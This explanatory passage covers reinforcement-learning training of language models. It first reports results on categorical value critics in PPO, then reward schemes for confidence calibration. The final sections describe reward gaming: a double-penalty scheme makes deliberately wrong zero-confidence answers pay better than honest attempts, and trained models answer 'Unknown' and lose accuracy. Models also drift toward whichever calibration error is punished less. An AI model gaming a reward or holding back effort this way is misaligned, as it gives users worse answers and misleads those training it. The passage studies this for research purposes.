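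*Start Classifying* (2026) checked such critics by having the language model finish each partial answer 256 times. The standard critic, trained to minimize squared error, overestimated answers that were likely to fail and underestimated those likely to succeed. The paper attributes these errors to imperfect training while the policy keeps changing. They are not maximization bias, because PPO doesn't take the highest of several estimates here.

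When the critic overestimates an unfinished answer's chance of success, the model learns less from rare successes. If the true chance is 10 per cent and the critic estimates 60 per cent, a success gets an advantage of 0.4 instead of 0.9, and a failure gets −0.6 instead of −0.1.

The proposed replacement is a categorical critic, which divides the range of values into 101 narrow bins and learns a probability for each. The training target is spread over two or three neighbouring bins. PPO still receives only the average of this distribution, so its policy update is unchanged. The first two rows below come from problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The last two are averages over five sets of competition problems.

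| | Standard critic | Categorical critic |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage after a correct answer | +0.227 | +0.458 |
| Average advantage after a wrong answer | −0.597 | −0.466 |
| Accuracy per attempt | 15.9% | 18.7% |
| Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts | 38.5% | 48.1% |

With the standard critic, failures therefore counted 2.6 times as much as successes. Balance is weak evidence of accuracy, because a critic that always predicted 0.5 would be perfectly balanced. The repeated completions are a better test. For partial answers with less than a 50% chance of success, the categorical critic cut the mean squared error from 0.296 to 0.121.

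With a simpler critic that had two categories, success and failure, the model solved 45.7 per cent of problems at least once, but its accuracy per attempt didn't improve. Classification alone therefore doesn't explain the whole gain. All these results come from one family of models with 4 to 7 billion parameters.

### Confidence stated in words

When a language model writes that it is 90 per cent sure, that figure is part of its answer. It need not match the critic's estimate or the reward model's score, and correcting either of them doesn't make the statement more honest. The confidence a model states depends on which statements training rewards.

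In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse rewards that depend on the model's stated confidence c and on whether its answer is right. In the table, p is the true probability that the answer is right, and the last column gives the model's highest expected reward for an honest attempt.

| Scheme | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Best expected reward |
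|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | p |
| Brier-based | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p² |
| Brier-based, double penalty | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | p(2p − 1) |

If the reward depends only on correctness, claiming certainty doesn't lower it, so training doesn't correct a model that starts out overconfident. Under the Brier-based scheme, the expected reward is 2pc − c², where p is the probability that the answer is correct and c is the model's stated confidence. This is highest when c equals p. Overstating and understating confidence by the same amount lower the expected reward equally, and a better chance of being right raises it.

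Doubling the penalty still rewards accurate confidence, but it can also make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right can expect −0.12 from an honest answer and 0 from a deliberately wrong one given with zero confidence. In the experiments, a model trained this way sometimes answered "Unknown" instead of attempting an answer. On a set of reading questions with some of the source texts removed, its accuracy was 53 per cent on the easiest questions and 10 per cent on the hardest, compared with 63 and 21 per cent after training for correctness alone. On one mathematics set, its accuracy fell to almost zero. The ordinary Brier-based scheme kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training in most of the tests.

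Tan and colleagues also built schemes that reward accurate confidence but punish overstatement less than understatement, or the reverse. A perfect learner would state its true chance of success under any of these schemes, but the trained models tended towards the error that was punished less. Training that rewarded only correctness produced the most overconfidence, schemes with lighter penalties for overstatement produced somewhat less, and the Brier-based scheme gave well-calibrated confidence on a large mathematics set. The pattern held across three small models with one exception, a model that often failed to follow the required answer format.
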